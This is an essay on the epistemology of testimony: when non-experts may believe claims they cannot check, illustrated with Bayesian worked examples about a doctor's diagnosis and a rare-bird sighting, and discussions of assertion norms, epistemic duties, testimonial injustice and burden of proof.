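# Believing and doubting claims you cannot check: what claimants owe, when skepticism is reasonable, and how non-experts can weigh expert disagreement

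## What does it mean to be unable to check a claim?

People learn most of what they believe about science, medicine, mathematics and history from someone else. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and good reasons for belief, call this source *testimony*. The term includes textbooks, weather forecasts and a friend's remark about breakfast, as well as statements in court. Epistemologists ask when a hearer (anyone who receives a claim and has to judge it) may believe a claimant (whoever makes the claim), how confident the hearer should be, and what the two owe each other. These questions are hardest when the hearer cannot check the claim herself.

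Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and she believes it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) gives the same diagnosis, along with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, as examples from a virtually endless list of things he believes without having the evidence for them.

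The patient cannot check the claim, partly because she lacks the training to read the trace of her own heartbeat. Lack of training comes in degrees. Hardwig thinks he could understand a study of how mass media affect voters, but could not judge whether its methods were any good. He cannot even read the books that support relativity, and after struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he suspects that no amount of study would change that. A hearer who lacks the training to judge a claim on its content is a non-expert about that claim, however much she knows about other things.

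A hearer may also lack access to the evidence. It may be in an archive, a company's files or a laboratory the hearer will never enter, or it may have vanished with the event. Access does not help much without training. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who say that a layman given free use of an observatory would not know how to use the instruments, and that if he somehow got a result that contradicted established science, he could rightly conclude that he had made a mistake.

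Lack of time can also prevent people from checking claims. Hardwig can imagine getting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, within the limits of his talent, but not for all of them. This obstacle is milder than a lack of training, because a hearer who is only short of time can test a few of a claimant's statements and draw a conclusion about the rest. Without the training, a hearer usually can't do this unless the claims have consequences that anyone can see, such as an eclipse occurring when predicted.

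### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the claimant

The patient has reasons for her belief, but they concern the doctor rather than her heart. She knows that the doctor works in a hospital, ran a test and has no obvious motive to mislead her. Hardwig describes the general case, in which one person, B, accepts a claim *p* because B has good grounds for thinking that someone else, A, has good grounds for it. A's reasons concern the content of the claim, while B's concern its source, chiefly whether A has done the inquiry that would produce evidence.

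Hardwig goes further and denies that B's reasons are evidence for *p* at all. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after B discovers that A has evidence. He also argues that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who holds the evidence itself, because nobody can establish a diagnosis by investigating what others believe about it. Both points are right about the total case that a profession has for a claim, but B can still learn something relevant to *p*. Before the appointment, the patient had little idea what was wrong with her. Afterwards, she has good grounds for thinking one answer much more probable than the rest. Hardwig allows that the disagreement depends on how one uses the word "evidence", and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

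Philosophers also disagree about what counts as testimony. C. A. J. Coady (1992) sets strict conditions, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The statement must be evidence for what it states, the speaker must have the competence or authority to make it truly, and it must bear on an unresolved question for people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that someone unreliable about spontaneous human combustion still testifies when he tells you that it happens all the time. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) counts any serious assertion aimed at communication as testimony, whatever its subject. Her broader definition is more useful for a non-expert, who would otherwise have to judge the speaker's competence, which she finds hard to do, before she knew whether she had received testimony.

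### Experts depend on experts

Scientists share this dependence with laypeople. Hardwig's best-known example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often high-energy light striking hydrogen produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that physicists and engineers worked about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford. About 50 physicists then worked perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis, and one of them put about 60 person-years into roughly a third of the data. From 300,000 interesting events, the team isolated 47 that involved charmed particles.

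No one could have done this experiment alone, and Bugg said that no single university or national laboratory could have either. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine.

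Hardwig then puts the case in abstract form. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C knows that A knows *m*, and works out *o* from it. D relies on B for *n* and on C for *o*, and derives *p* from both. E hears about *p* from D. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows *p* and no individual member does. He finds the second option easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. Someone could also reply that nobody knows *p*, but then most of modern science would not count as knowledge, and Hardwig leaves that option to "a courageous enough epistemologist".

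The example shows that trust is part of how experts come to know things, but not that any particular trust is well placed. This is a problem for Hardwig's view that a rational layman defers to experts. The layman may raise an objection, but the expert must judge whether it has any force, and the layman may simply have to accept that it fails "even though it still seems good to him". The exceptions are objections that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig also admits that a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks, since confirming a suspicion about his doctor would generally take a doctor's knowledge. He can ask other doctors, but then he depends on them too. This leaves open where B's good reasons to believe in A come from, and whether B needs any.

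### Does trust need support?

David Hume and Thomas Reid, two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, gave opposite answers to the question of what entitles us to believe testimony, and philosophers still divide along the same lines. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume treats testimony as one more kind of evidence from experience. We rely on reports, he argues, because we have found that they usually match the facts. He goes on to use this against reports of miracles. As Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, Hume called no kind of reasoning more common or more useful, and most philosophers on both sides agree that we learn from testimony. Philosophers call Hume's side reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference.

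In *The Philosophy of Reid*, Reid holds that trust comes first. He describes two principles built into human nature, one to speak the truth and the other to believe what people say. Even the greatest liars, he says, tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. If nature had left hearers evenly balanced between belief and disbelief, he argues, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear. He adds that if trust grew out of experience and reasoning, it would be weakest in children and strongest in the wise, and he thinks the opposite is obvious.

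Reid's argument from childhood explains well where trust comes from, but it settles less than he wanted, because an inborn habit can still need supervision. Reid partly concedes this when he describes reason maturing and learning "to suspect testimony in some cases".

Coady made the strongest argument for Reid's side. To show from experience that testimony is generally reliable, I would have to compare many reports with the facts, but I know most of the facts from other reports. If I use Bill to confirm Alice, I need Carly to confirm Bill, and the chain either never ends or returns to Alice. I don't have time to check everything myself, since that would include a good deal of history, medicine and biology. If trust needed that kind of support, hardly anyone would be entitled to believe anything on another person's word.

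Fricker grants nearly all of this. She agrees that nobody can justify testimony as a whole from outside, but says that nobody has to. A hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement, and she can often get them. Fricker breaks trustworthiness into sincerity (the speaker believes what she says) and competence (if she sincerely says it, it is so). Her main argument against Reid's side is that false statements are common, on some subjects very common, so an assertion alone is not enough reason to believe it. A blanket right to believe would permit gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the case of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, about whom the reader knows nothing. Believing him seems irresponsible, and the default-trust view has a hard time explaining why.

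Under her own rule, hearers may assume a speaker is sincere if they stay alert for signs of insincerity and notice none. On the same terms, they may assume he is competent about everyday matters such as his name, his job or what he ate this morning. On other matters, they may not presume competence and need specific knowledge of his talents and circumstances. They may therefore believe a passer-by about his breakfast, but they need to know more about him before believing a diagnosis he offers.

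Critics have questioned Fricker's requirement that hearers stay alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at telling when a statement is false. If so, watching a speaker's manner protects hearers much less than Fricker supposes, though other researchers interpret the evidence differently. Small children also pose a difficulty for her view, because they learn from their parents long before they can assess anyone.

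These objections weaken Fricker's view less for technical claims than they might seem to. They mostly concern sincerity, whereas non-experts usually struggle to judge a doctor's or physicist's competence, which nobody can see in a person's face. Her demand for specific grounds seems right for such claims, but it should not be too strict. A patient's grounds for trusting her doctor include his licence, a hospital's decision to employ him and perhaps another doctor's recommendation, all of which are themselves testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines reductionism as requiring that a hearer's supporting reasons not ultimately rest on testimony, a standard the patient probably fails to meet. Fricker's 1994 version requires only that the support not rest on the word of the speaker in question, which the patient can manage. Alvin Goldman's work on rival experts addresses the further problem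 of how she should choose when two doctors contradict each other.

### How much should a hearer's confidence move?

*Credence*, a person's confidence in a claim expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, often describes belief more accurately than the all-or-nothing terms used so far. The *prior* is the credence a claim deserves before the new evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

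Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Write *H* for the claim and *E* for the evidence. The probability of *H* given *E* is P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*), and the same formula holds for not-*H*. Dividing one by the other cancels P(*E*) and leaves:

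odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one in ten people with a patient's symptoms has a certain condition. Her prior is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Her doctor says that she has it. Doctors like him give this diagnosis to 90 percent of people who have the condition and 5 percent of those who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio (1/9 × 18) gives odds of 2 to 1, so her credence should be about 0.67.

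She reached this credence without understanding any cardiology. The two percentages describe the doctor, so the rule lets her use evidence about a source to judge how confident to be in what the source says. If the doctor gave everyone the same diagnosis, the ratio would be 1 and his diagnosis would give her no reason to change her credence, however impressive his credentials.

The rule also makes sense of Fricker's warning to separate the evidence a hearer already has about *p* from the evidence she gets from a given speaker's asserting it. The first belongs in the prior and the second in the likelihood ratio. A hearer who judges a speaker unreliable because the claim is surprising counts the same doubt twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood ratio.

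Bayes' rule does not settle the disagreement between Hume's side and Reid's, because the patient still needs the figures 90 and 5 and will most likely get them from other people.

### Three meanings of "ought"

The question "Should the patient believe her doctor?" can be read in at least three ways, and much confusion about doubt and proof comes from switching between them.

One reading concerns what her evidence supports. Feldman and Conee hold in *Evidentialism* (1985) that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether her belief is justified. In this sense, she ought to have a credence of about 0.67, whether or not she ever discusses it with anyone.

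"Ought" can also refer to what people in a discussion owe each other, such as a reason or a reply. Philosophers call these dialectical obligations. (A related debate, over the norms of assertion, is about what a claimant must have before asserting anything.) A doctor who brushes aside a patient's sensible question has let the patient down, but the diagnosis is no less likely to be right if any competent colleague could have answered the question. A quack may also answer every question fluently and still be wrong.

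The remaining sense is moral or practical. With a credence of 0.67, the patient may be wise to start taking a cheap and harmless tablet today but foolish to agree to surgery without a second opinion. A reporter who thinks an accusation is probably true may still do wrong to print it. Claims in such cases can be equally probable, but the consequences of acting on them if they are false differ.

Philosophers disagree about whether that last consideration can also affect what one should *believe*. Fricker says a fuller version of her account would include the costs of error in deciding when belief is rational, because we are less ready to accept a statement unchecked when much depends on it. On Feldman and Conee's view, the costs cannot affect whether a belief is justified, because they are not part of the evidence. They could still give the patient a reason to seek more evidence.

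## Does making a claim oblige anyone to believe it?

A birdwatcher tells the warden of a nature reserve that she saw an aquatic warbler on the marsh that morning, a small songbird that is rare in that part of the world and easy to confuse with a common relative. She took no photograph and the bird has gone, so the warden cannot check. Her claim commits her to something, and it may also put the warden under an obligation. He might owe her attention, a reply, belief or some action, and each of these needs a separate argument.

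### What the speaker takes on

Timothy Williamson proposed the best-known strict norm of assertion, that you should assert that *p* only if you know that *p*. It would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement, even one that never mentioned knowledge. It would also explain why a speaker who falls back on "I think so" or "probably" seems to be retreating, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives two more arguments. "It is raining, but I do not know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. And nobody should announce "My ticket lost" before hearing the result of a lottery, however many tickets were sold, so high probability alone does not seem to be enough. Many philosophers find these arguments unconvincing.

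Jennifer Lackey (2007) argues in *Norms of Assertion* that people sometimes assert what they do not know and deserve no criticism for it. In one of her cases, a pediatrician has studied the evidence and found no link between vaccines and autism. Doctors diagnose his own daughter with autism soon after a vaccination, and in his grief he stops believing there is no link, though he knows the evidence shows it. He realizes that grief caused the change, and he tells a parent who asks that there is none. He does not believe this, so he does not know it, yet he has told the parent what he should. Lackey's rule is that one should assert *p* only if it is reasonable for one to believe *p* and one asserts it at least partly for that reason.

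Lackey's rule suits the hearers in this report better. A parent who cannot read the vaccine studies wants to know what they support, and the doctor's state of mind matters to her only as a sign of that. But neither rule covers what the hearer must do, and the warden cannot tell whether the birdwatcher has followed either one.

### An assurance the hearer may decline

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that when I tell you something, I openly take responsibility for its being true, and my taking responsibility gives you a reason to believe it. My words are more than a sign of what I believe. Moran compares this to a promise. If I tell you the shop is open and it isn't, you have a right to complain.

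Moran contrasts telling with ordinary evidence. A footprint loses its value to a detective who learns that someone left it on purpose to make him believe something. A speaker always produces her words on purpose, and we rely on them anyway, so Moran concludes that words cannot work as footprints do. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words*, replies that the footprint is suspect only because we imagine someone trying to mislead us, and that evidence someone deliberately produced for our benefit can be good. Graham also doubts that all telling is assurance, since small children tell us where their toys are without vouching for anything.

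Graham's objection seems right, and what Moran himself says about bystanders supports it. Moran holds that someone who overhears the birdwatcher gets the same reason to believe her as the warden does, although only the warden may complain if she is wrong. Graham compares this to speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but every driver can infer from the threat of enforcement that most others will not go much too fast. If Graham is right, an assurance gives people reason to believe a claim by making it more likely that the speaker has good grounds, and the warden can include it in a likelihood ratio along with everything else he knows about her.

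On Moran's account, the speaker has obligations that the hearer can hold her to, but the hearer has no obligation to accept what she says. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* describes telling as an invitation, which the hearer may decline.

Sanford Goldberg places more of the obligation on hearers in *Conversational Pressure* (2020). He argues that we owe people our attention when they address us, so that even a pedestrian lost in thought owes some to a street vendor selling newspapers. When someone asserts something, we also owe her the respect due to a person who presents herself as an authority on the matter. For Goldberg, this means basing our response on a proper assessment of how much authority she has, but we need not presume that she is trustworthy. This duty requires little more than weighing the evidence properly, but it gives the speaker grounds for complaint against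 a hearer who fails to do so.

*Proper Social and Epistemic Expectations In Speech Exchange*, a 2022 reply to Goldberg, goes further, arguing that a hearer wrongs a speaker merely by not believing her. That is too strong. Suppose a second birdwatcher, just as honest, says she searched the marsh all morning and there was no warbler. If every claim obliged the warden to believe it, he would have to believe both birdwatchers.

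### Does silence mean acceptance?

If the warden just nods and says nothing, Goldberg thinks the birdwatcher may normally assume that he has not rejected her claim. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) explains Goldberg's argument that conversation is cooperative, and that someone who silently rejects what he hears gives the others a false picture of where he stands. In Klieber's example, Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu, who knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", says nothing. On Goldberg's view, Charly may presume that Burcu does not disagree. Goldberg also offers stronger versions, in which silence shows that the hearer accepts the claim or, where people are seriously exchanging information, that he believes it. He points to proverbs in ten languages that say silence is consent, and to organizations that treat a proposal as adopted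 if nobody objects.

He allows many exceptions. The presumption lapses if the hearer is in a large crowd, if politeness requires silence, if speaking up would be costly or dangerous, or if the matter is trivial.

Lackey thinks there are too many exceptions for the rule to hold. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) gives five ordinary reasons why people keep quiet when they disagree. They may be saving their objections for when they matter. They may lack power, as a prisoner does before a guard. They may be shy, or come from a culture in which objecting is rude. Silence also has several conventional meanings, some of them opposed. Finally, they may be tired or thinking about a sick relative. These reasons are so varied, and so hard to see from outside, that a speaker can seldom tell which one applies. Lackey was answering an earlier, unpublished version of Goldberg's argument, but the point applies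 to the book as well, because exceptions should be unusual and these reasons are common.

Goldberg replies that we accept other presumptions that are often overridden, such as the presumption that what people tell us is true. This example gives him too little support, because that presumption is itself disputed. Klieber proposes interpreting silences case by case and argues that some communicate dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies.

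Claims that a hearer cannot check add a further difficulty, because a hearer who has not rejected such a claim may not have accepted it either. A non-expert usually has no objection to make and no grounds for agreeing. Goldberg does say that hearers have some reason to speak up if they merely have doubts, and a non-expert can easily do so by saying that she is in no position to judge.

People who can judge a claim owe more than those who cannot. In *The Duty to Object* (2018), Lackey argues that we have a duty to correct false or unwarranted statements, and that the duty is partly epistemic, meaning that it concerns truth and not only harm. If I know that a colleague is relying on an inaccurate data set and say nothing, she may fairly resent it even if no practical harm follows. Because nobody could correct every falsehood, Lackey compares the duty to charity. We have latitude about when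 to fulfill it, and it weakens when others have already objected. The duty also grows with status. Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. People used significantly fewer slurs after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers.

Sometimes a listener has no latitude about whether to object. A cancer researcher has tried a treatment for three years and found it useless and often harmful. At a conference, he hears someone speak hopefully of it. Lackey says he has to speak up, just as a passer-by has to pull a drowning child from a pond.

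An expert's silence is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert would have objected if the claim were false. If ten specialists hear a false claim and each independently has a 30 percent chance of objecting, they will all stay silent about 3 times in 100. If nine of them are waiting for the most senior one to speak, the silence of all ten is roughly as strong evidence as the silence of one.

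### Is there a duty to believe?

In *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties* (2010), Mark Nelson argues that there are things we ought not to believe but nothing that we ought to believe on purely epistemic grounds. The warden's view of the marsh justifies him in believing that there are reeds, that there are more than ten, that there are more than eleven, that there are reeds or elephants, and so on without end. He cannot have a duty to believe all of these, and his practical interests, rather than the evidence, determine which ones matter.

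Lackey reports an older argument from William Alston and Alvin Plantinga that duties require control and that nobody can believe at will. Chase Wrenn takes a third position in *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*. He accepts that people may have duties to believe things but says these duties are moral.

Mona Simion (2024), in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues the opposite, that we are obliged to form and update beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated, meaning that nothing else we have cancels it. Her examples of people who fail to do so include climate change deniers and vaccine skeptics. On her view, evidence need not already be "in the head", as Catharine Saint-Croix (2025) puts it in a review, so a hearer cannot escape the obligation by refusing to look. Others defend duties to believe on different grounds. Matthew McGrath (2025), in *We have positive epistemic duties*, argues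 that a duty to believe can hold even when a person does not fully appreciate how strong her evidence is. Jonathan Ichikawa (2022), in *You Ought to Have Known*, calls failing to believe what one should a central kind of mistake, alongside believing what one should not.

Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, agrees with Nelson that we probably never have a duty to add any particular belief, but thinks we may still have a looser duty that leaves us some choice in how we meet it.

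Nelson's argument is strongest for propositions that nobody has raised. Once the birdwatcher has picked one out of the endless supply and asserted it, the warden is considering it and cannot avoid having some degree of confidence in it. If he was 1 percent confident before she spoke and stays there afterwards, his confidence goes against his evidence. That breaches Nelson's own negative duty, if the duty is extended from beliefs to degrees of confidence. So a claim can require a hearer to change his confidence without requiring him to believe it.

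Simion's condition that the evidence be available also limits what she can ask of a non-expert. A proof in a public library is available to a mathematician, but most other readers have only indirect evidence available, such as the fact that mathematicians accept the proof.

### When claimant and hearer are both rational

Suppose an aquatic warbler is on the marsh on one morning in a hundred at this time of year. The warden also knows that, in seasons when researchers netted the marsh's birds and so knew what was there, experienced birdwatchers reported the warbler on 90 percent of the mornings when it was present and on 2 percent of those when it was absent.

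His prior is 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 90/2, or 45. By the odds rule from the previous section, his odds after her report are 45 to 99, or a credence of about 0.31. Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 mornings, the bird is present on 100, and watchers report it on 90 of them. It is absent on the other 9,900, and they report it on 198 of those. So 90 of the 288 reports are true, or about 31%.

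The birdwatcher is 95 percent sure because she watched the bird through a telescope for five minutes at close range and saw the clear pale stripe down the middle of its crown. If she began with the same prior, reaching 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, took evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. Her statement gives the warden evidence with a ratio of only 45, because the warden can't examine her memory of the sighting.

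Her confidence is reasonable only because something distinguishes her from the many people who make the same report in error. Most of them presumably glimpsed a streaky bird in poor light. If she also had only a glimpse, she should apply those error rates to herself and lower her confidence to about 31 percent.

The warden can doubt her report without calling her a liar, because the 2 percent covers honest mistakes. He has become about thirty times more confident than he was, and she can reasonably ask him for that much. She cannot ask him to be as sure as she is. To match her confidence on her word alone, he would have to know that people like her report an absent warbler less than once in 2,000 mornings. A second report from an equally reliable person who saw the bird separately would make him as sure as she is. It would multiply his odds by 45 again, to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

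### Believing on too little evidence

W. K. Clifford and William James wrote the classic statements on whether a listener may simply choose to believe a claim. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it off full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was safe. He concludes that it is always wrong for anyone to believe something on insufficient evidence. He argues that beliefs are never private, since each one shapes what a person passes on to others. In *The Duty to Listen*, Hrishikesh Joshi and Robin McKenna draw on this idea and treat a community's knowledge as common property that listeners have to help maintain.

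Clifford thought people could believe a claim they had not checked themselves if they had reasonable grounds to think that the person making it knew the matter and was speaking truthfully. He would take a chemist's word about how to make a substance, but not for the claim that an oxygen atom has kept the same weight throughout all time, because no human being could know that.

James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two aims in forming beliefs, gaining truth and avoiding error, and that Clifford cared only about the second. Someone who never believes without sufficient evidence will miss some truths. James says we may let our feelings decide when each option seems possible to us, the choice is unavoidable and important, and evidence cannot settle it. Sometimes believing something helps make it true, as when trusting that another person likes me makes me likeable.

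James's two aims can be put into numbers if a true belief is worth 1, a false belief is worth −*c*, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Believing a claim with probability *p* is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If error is nine times as bad as truth is good, the threshold is 0.9, so the birdwatcher, at 0.95, may believe the claim while the warden, at 0.31, suspends judgment. If error is twice as bad, the threshold is two-thirds, and the warden may disbelieve the claim because he gives it a 0.69 probability of being false. Both can follow James and still reach different conclusions. But no value of *c* makes belief the warden's best choice, because at 0.31 disbelief is always worth more than belief.

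James agrees with Clifford about most technical claims. He says it makes no difference to most of us whether we have a theory of X-rays. Nothing forces us to choose, so we should keep weighing the reasons.

### Acting without believing

Often, though, we have to choose what to do. Clifford saw that we can do this without forming a belief. He says we sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting is one way to get better evidence.

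Suppose the warden must decide whether to close a path through the reeds for the day. If the bird is absent, closing the path inconveniences walkers, which he counts as a loss of 1. If it is present and he leaves the path open, walkers will drive it off, which he counts as a loss of 10. If *p* is the probability that the bird is present, he should close the path when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9 percent. Before the birdwatcher spoke, he put *p* at 1 percent and had no reason to close the path. Now he puts it at 31 percent and should close it, although he still thinks she is probably mistaken.

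A committee that keeps the region's official list of rare birds might reject the same report even if its members thought it 90 percent likely to be right, because a false entry can mislead people for decades. So a claimant who wants something done should argue about the harm that could come from acting or not acting, and need not convince everyone of the claim first. Likewise, a hearer's disbelief is not by itself a reason to do nothing.

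### When withholding belief is unjust

The warden's freedom to doubt depends on his figures being honest. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007; not the Elizabeth Fricker of the previous section) describes what happens when they aren't. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give her less credibility than she deserves. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black man on trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite the evidence that he is telling the truth. In such cases the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity and affects him across different areas of life. Fricker holds that, beyond any practical harm, this treatment wrongs him as a knower, someone capable of giving knowledge to others.

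Suppose the warden assumes, because of the birdwatcher's accent or race, that when no warbler is there, people like her report one 30 percent of the time instead of 2. The likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 3, and his credence after her report falls from 31 percent to about 3. His arithmetic is correct, but he does her an injustice by estimating her reliability from her accent or race, which have no bearing on it, instead of from her experience and how well she saw the bird.

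The warden may not notice, since a prejudiced estimate feels like any other. Fricker asks hearers to make a habit of suspecting that prejudice has lowered their estimate and raising it to compensate. When they cannot tell how much to raise it, they can treat it as less certain or look for more evidence. Some philosophers think she ties the wrong too closely to prejudice, and that a hearer can wrong a speaker in the same way even when prejudice plays no part, by preventing her from passing on what she knows. Even on that wider view, the warden does her no injustice by stopping at 31 percent, provided he would have stopped there for anyone with her experience and as good a view of the bird.

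## Who has the burden of proof?

If someone doubts a claim and asks for support, a claimant with the burden of proof must provide it or give up the claim. *On the Burden of Proof* (Cargile 1997) traces the phrase to the courts, where a judge decided which claims needed proving and which side had to prove them. Most disagreements have no judge, so people often argue about who has to prove what before offering any proof.

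The simplest rule is that anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked. It comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory founded by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that treats argument as a way to settle a difference of opinion by testing each side's position. If Ann says a painting is a forgery and Ben says it is genuine, each must defend their own claim if the other asks. If Ben says only that he isn't convinced, he has put forward no standpoint and has nothing to defend.

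When both sides owe a defense, it can matter who goes first, as two conversations in van Eemeren and Houtlosser's *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) show. In one, a woman accuses a man of dropping her purple vase, and when he denies it, she tells him to make her believe he didn't. In the other, someone mentions that Jan's train to Warsaw leaves at ten, and a listener who thinks otherwise has to say why. Asking the person who disagrees to go first is unfair in the first conversation and reasonable in the second, because an accusation upsets what the two people had taken for granted about each other and a remark about a train doesn't. The person who mentioned the train must still defend the time, but only once the listener has given a reason to doubt it.

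### Shifting the burden

People often try to shift the burden of proof to each other. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, describes a politician who asks why his constituents are the targets of "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government's spokesman replies that it is doing its best to retrain employees and proceed humanely. By answering, he seems to accept that the cutbacks are savage and unacceptable, so the politician never has to show it. Walton thinks the spokesman's strongest reply would have been to ask the politician to justify that description. Borrowing from the nineteenth-century rhetorician Richard Whately, he compares the mistake to troops leaving a fort they could easily hold and losing in the open.

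A claimant can also shift the burden by saying that nobody has proved her wrong. Textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and usually list it as a fallacy, but Walton argues that it is sometimes reasonable. In one of his cases, a customer who has lost her receipt wants compensation from a dry cleaner for a missing dress. The cleaner's books have no record of the dress, and the judge rules for him. She could not win by saying that he can't prove she never brought it in. In another case, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy, and a commission reasonably concludes that he probably isn't one.

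The likelihood ratio explains why the commission's argument works and the customer's would not. Suppose the FBI would find evidence against four out of five spies and never against an innocent person. Finding nothing is then five times as probable if Bob is innocent, so the odds that he is a spy fall to a fifth of what they were. But hardly any cleaner could prove that a customer never brought in a dress, even if she never did, so the judge learns almost nothing from his failure to prove it. As with an expert's silence, the lack of a disproof supports a claim only if someone would probably have disproved it by now if it were false.

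### Having evidence and giving it

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, argue that people use "burden of proof" for two separate obligations. A person with an *attitudinal* burden must have enough evidence for what she believes, while a person with a *dialectical* burden must present evidence in a discussion. They compare this to the difference between needing a visa to be in a foreign country and having to show it at the airport.

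Someone in pain has excellent evidence that he is in pain, but he doesn't need to present it unless the question comes up. If a drill sergeant tells him he is fine, he can't show the sergeant the feeling itself, but he can writhe or point out that a girder fell on him. This meets at least some of his dialectical burden, which is to give reasons to others, and if the sergeant still disagrees, it is the sergeant's turn to give reasons. He still has his attitudinal burden, which is to have evidence for a belief for as long as he holds it.

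Experts are often in the injured man's position when they talk to non-experts. A cardiologist can show a patient that he is trained and has studied the trace of her heartbeat, or point to something she can see for herself. If she rejects all of that and demands the evidence itself, she is asking for something she could not use.

### Does the burden fall on the positive claim?

Whether a claim is worded positively or negatively is a poor guide to whether it needs support. "The drug is safe" is positive and "The drug does no serious harm" is negative, but they mean nearly the same thing. Defenders of the popular slogan that the burden of proof is on whoever makes the positive claim often say that nobody can prove a negative and that nobody owes the impossible. But people prove negatives all the time, for example by opening a fridge to show that there is no milk in it.

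A related slogan is that whoever asserts must prove. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, finds three readings that place the burden on only one side. It could fall on whoever speaks first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes the positive claim. These readings can conflict. If a woman says the Earth is round and her husband says it isn't, she spoke first and made the positive claim, but he said the controversial thing. Only the second reading gives the sensible answer, that the burden is his. Aijaz and colleagues reject the slogan as a general principle because people need evidence for what they believe whether or not they say it aloud, and they need not defend an assertion that is obvious.

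People often cite Bertrand Russell's teapot to support the slogan that whoever makes a positive claim must prove it. Russell invented the teapot in 1952 for an article about the existence of God. If he claimed that a china teapot was orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, and added that it was too small for any telescope to detect, nobody could prove him wrong. But he would be talking nonsense, he wrote, if he then said that nobody should doubt the claim since nobody could disprove it. Russell was right, but the person making the claim owes evidence because the teapot is so improbable to begin with, and the claim's being positive has little to do with it. The claim that a teapot-sized rock is orbiting there is just as positive and just as hard to check, yet an astronomer would accept it because the space between the planets contains a great many rocks.

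Aijaz and colleagues put the dialectical burden on anyone who asserts something outrageous, partly to save time. Another reason is that some outrageous claims resist any rebuttal. A person who says that the Crimean War was a hoax can dismiss every document as part of the hoax, so asking for his reasons is more likely to be productive than trying to refute him. He may not have to prove much before the other side owes him a reply. It might be enough to say that he learned it from an expert or a government leak.

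The attitudinal burden, though, falls equally on both sides. A person who is sure that there is no teapot needs evidence. She has plenty, since people make teapots and nobody in 1952 could have put one into orbit around the sun. The lack of sightings doesn't support her view, because telescopes couldn't detect the teapot even if it were there.

### A flat-earth dispute

Bodlović describes a dispute between Diane, who says that the Earth is a globe, and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society, who thinks that it is a disc and that the scientific evidence is fabricated. Both have taken a position, so under the defend-if-asked rule both must defend it. But many writers hold that Diane's claim is a *presumption*, meaning that it stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. The claim is a presumption because the evidence makes it by far the most plausible answer, so Steve must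 argue first.

To persuade Steve, Diane still needs premises that he accepts, and he has rejected the evidence that nearly everyone else relies on. Bodlović thinks this is why Steve may either argue that the Earth is flat or explain why he rejects the usual view. If he explains that the government fabricated the evidence, he won't convince Diane, but he will give her a premise to work with. She can reply that the government could just as well have invented the flat-earth theory to distract the public from a controversial health law. Her reply doesn't show that the Earth is round, but it stops Steve from winning by showing that his own premises give him no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one.

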